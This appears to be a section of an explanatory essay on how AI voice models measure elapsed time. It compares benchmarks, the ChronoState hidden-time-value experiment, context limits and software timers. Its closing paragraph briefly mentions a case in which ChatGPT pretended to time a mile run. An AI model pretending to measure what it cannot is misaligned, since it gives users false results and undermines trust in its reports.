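Thinking Machines Lab designed a test called TimeSpeak, which measures whether a model starts speaking at the right times without a further prompt. In one example, the user asks for a reminder to breathe every four seconds. *Native Interaction Models* (2026) lists a score of 64.7% for the lab's model and 4.3% for OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0 at its minimal reasoning setting.

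Much of this gap probably comes from when each model can speak rather than how well it measures time. A turn-based voice model can't give a reminder after four seconds of silence, because no software runs it then. The same OpenAI model scored 2.9% on CueSpeak, a companion test of simultaneous speech, while the lab's model scored 81.7%. A fairer comparison would give the OpenAI model a software timer that runs it every four seconds. It might then do well on the breathing task without any sense of duration.

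The lab's model also failed more than a third of the test, even though the lab built both. A four-second request spans only 20 slices, so success on one is weak evidence that the model can handle a ten-minute request.

No independent group appears to have published a TimeSpeak result for the model. Thinking Machines Lab has encouraged outside testing, and its *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) offers grants of $100,000 each for research that could include "independent, fair evaluations". But two benchmarks of similar systems from autumn 2026, *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) and *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), don't include the lab's model. The lab planned a wider release later in 2026. In July it released a general-purpose model instead, and its *Inkling* (2026) still describes the interactive system as something the lab has "previewed".

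*Game-Time* (2025) tested voice systems including Moshi, Gemini-Live and GPT-realtime, and found that nearly all of them did much worse when a task had time constraints.

The closest later release is OpenAI's GPT-Live, which also listens and speaks at the same time. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports a gain of 30 percentage points over GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench, which tests how a system handles pauses, turns and interruptions. It reports no test of elapsed time.

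He and colleagues tested GPT-Live and six other systems on recorded user audio, and their results show that even conversational timing is hard to measure. GPT-Live passed 86% of the timing items when they timed its speech as the user would hear it. When they subtracted a network delay of about 1.5 seconds, its score fell to 56%. One likely reason is a test that inserts 1.5 seconds of silence into the middle of the user's sentence and fails any system that speaks during it. If GPT-Live started too early, the delay could have pushed its reply past the end of the silence and allowed it to pass.

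None of these items requires a system to wait for a stated number of seconds. The countdown task, for example, checks the order of the numbers and the final word, but not the time between numbers. A system could therefore do well on *InteractionBench* even if it cannot time a set interval.

### Elapsed time as a hidden value

ChronoState, the August 2026 experiment by Siavoshian and colleagues, doesn't need a continuous stream. Software measures the elapsed time τ in seconds and converts it into 31 numbers:

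sin(τ/*T*<sub>1</sub>), cos(τ/*T*<sub>1</sub>), …, sin(τ/*T*<sub>15</sub>), cos(τ/*T*<sub>15</sub>), log(1 + τ)

The 15 constants *T* range from 2 seconds to a week. The logarithm gives the rough size of the interval, and the waves help to distinguish times of similar size. At 35 points inside the model, these numbers then adjust its activations *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + α(γ*h* + β)

Here the multiplication is element by element, γ and β depend on the 31 numbers, and α controls how strongly they act. Training starts with α at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before. The original weights of the model, Qwen2.5-3B, stay frozen, and training updates only the new parts and some small adapters, which together make up about 0.3% of the parameters.

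The prompt describes a situation and offers four actions, one of them correct. Five kinds of situation have a single time limit:

| Situation in the prompt | Before the limit | After the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A stored result with a fixed lifetime | Reuse it | Refresh it |
| A background job of known length | Wait | Retrieve the result |
| A deadline and a known amount of work | Wait | Report that the deadline is missed |
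| A usage quota that resets | Wait for the reset | Retrieve |
| A session that goes stale when idle | Continue | Ask the user to confirm |

For a forty-minute job, the model should wait if τ is 600 seconds and retrieve the result if τ is 10,800 seconds. A sixth kind combines several limits, which the model must apply in a fixed order of priority.

| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| True time as a hidden value | 93.1% |
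| True time as a hidden value and in the prompt | 93.1% |
| No time | 55.1% |
| Hidden value taken from another item | 33.2% |
| Model trained on hidden values, time only in the prompt | 54.3% |
| Model trained on times in the prompt, time in the prompt | 98.9% |
| Untrained model, time in the prompt | 37.4% |
| Untrained model, no time | 37.3% |

A model that isn't given the time can still get about half the items right, because most prompts narrow the choice to two actions. The trained model followed the hidden value in about 91% of cases where the prompt gave a different time, so a broken clock would cause it to make confident mistakes.

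The last two rows show that a correct timestamp did not help this small model until it was trained to use one. Models also needed training in TicToc, which used preference pairs, and in *Timely Machine*, which used timed examples. Training seems to matter more than whether the model receives the time as text or as a hidden value.

The trained model did fairly well on durations that were not in its training data. It was trained on eight durations between ten seconds and a week, and it scored 83.8% on seven others within that range. It did much worse on items about a quota alone, since its training had included quotas only in combination with other limits. It scored 50.7% on these items, often waiting after the quota had already reset. A simple linear model with hand-made features scored 71.4% on the same items.

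The task is also much narrower than deciding whether to check a share price again, because the prompt states the time limit and the model never has to judge how quickly a fact changes. A short program that applies the rules scores 100%, and Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code for simple decisions like this.

They argue that a hidden value is useful because users can't edit it and it can't get lost in a long prompt. However, it may not save computation. If the adjustment applies to every token in the context, as the formula suggests, a new value of τ would change all the activations and invalidate the cached results, just as changing a timestamp at the top of the prompt would.

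### Pulses without an accumulator

The slices in an interaction model resemble the pulses of the pacemaker in Gibbon's clock, but they arrive more regularly because electronic hardware sets their rate. The context records the slices, but no separate accumulator holds the total. The model has to estimate the total from that record, so its errors are more likely to come from the estimate than from the timing of the slices.

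Experimenters could test whether these errors grow as they do in animals by asking for a reminder after 4, 16 and 64 seconds, many times each, and measuring the spread of the response times. The spread should quadruple at each step if the model has the scalar property, and stay at about one slice if it counts almost perfectly.

In ChronoState, an outside clock serves as both the pacemaker and the accumulator, and the model only makes the comparison. Software calculates the values of the sine and cosine waves from a clock reading when it needs them, so nothing oscillates while the model is idle, even though the waves resemble the oscillators of the beat-frequency model.

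### What the slices leave out

The number of slices shows how long a session has lasted, but not the date or local time. The system still needs one clock reading at the start to work those out.

The slices also stop when the user hangs up. *PERSIST* (2026) gives a voice model a memory across sessions and labels each item with its session number and the time within that session. These labels can show that a remark came five minutes into the third session but not whether that session was yesterday or last year, so a harness would have to store the date as well.

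Long sessions can also make a model lose track of time. Uberti and Malkani explain that GPT-Live's context grows throughout a call and can eventually exceed the model's limit. The system then prepares a second copy of the model with a shortened context and switches to it without interrupting the conversation. Any count based on the removed input is lost. If a user asked for a ten-minute timer five minutes before the switch, a model that relied only on the remaining input could be five minutes late, unless the shortened context recorded when the timer began.

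A bigger context only postpones this. The size of the interaction model's context is not public, but Inkling's holds up to a million tokens. Even if each slice took only one token, a million tokens would last about 56 hours. Sound and video probably need several tokens per slice, which would shorten that time considerably.

Some models break down much sooner. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) replayed recorded conversations to models that listen and speak at once. Without the paper's fixes, the model typically went silent after about 9 minutes and began producing gibberish after about 13, so a ten-minute timer would have ended during the silence.

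A poor connection can also disturb the count, and Thinking Machines Lab lists delayed frames among its system's limitations. If the frames never arrive, the model will underestimate how much time has passed. The transport software that OpenAI uses handles short delays better, because it stretches the sound to fill a gap and then speeds it up until it catches up with real time.

### When an ordinary clock is enough

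Built-in timing is most useful when the system has to act within a second or so. A model can't call a clock tool to detect whether a speaker has finished or is only taking a breath, because the result would arrive too late. For longer intervals, a clock is more accurate and requires far fewer resources.

| Task | Suitable source of time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replying, pausing or interrupting | Continuous input | The cue is in the speech, and a tool call is too slow |
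| A breathing reminder every four seconds | Continuous input or a software timer | Either can work, but the timer won't lose count |
| A ten-minute kitchen timer | Software timer | It keeps running if the call ends |
| Judging the age of an earlier result | Timestamps | The gap may cover several sessions |
| A job that runs for days | Log and scheduler | The model doesn't need to run while it waits |

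Keeping a model running just to track time is expensive. OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live-1's voice layer, so a ten-minute timer would cost 50 cents, timing the three-hour absence in the video example would cost $9, and timing a three-day job would cost $216. A written clock reading takes about 20 tokens and is just as accurate after three days as after ten minutes.

Both methods could apply to the mile run that ChatGPT pretended to time. A time of 7 minutes and 42 seconds is 2,310 slices, and a 5% error in the model's estimate would be 23 seconds, a big difference to a runner. But the model could listen for "go" and "done" and have the harness start and stop a stopwatch. Even a 1.5-second network delay would hardly affect the result, because it would shift the start and finish by about the same amount.
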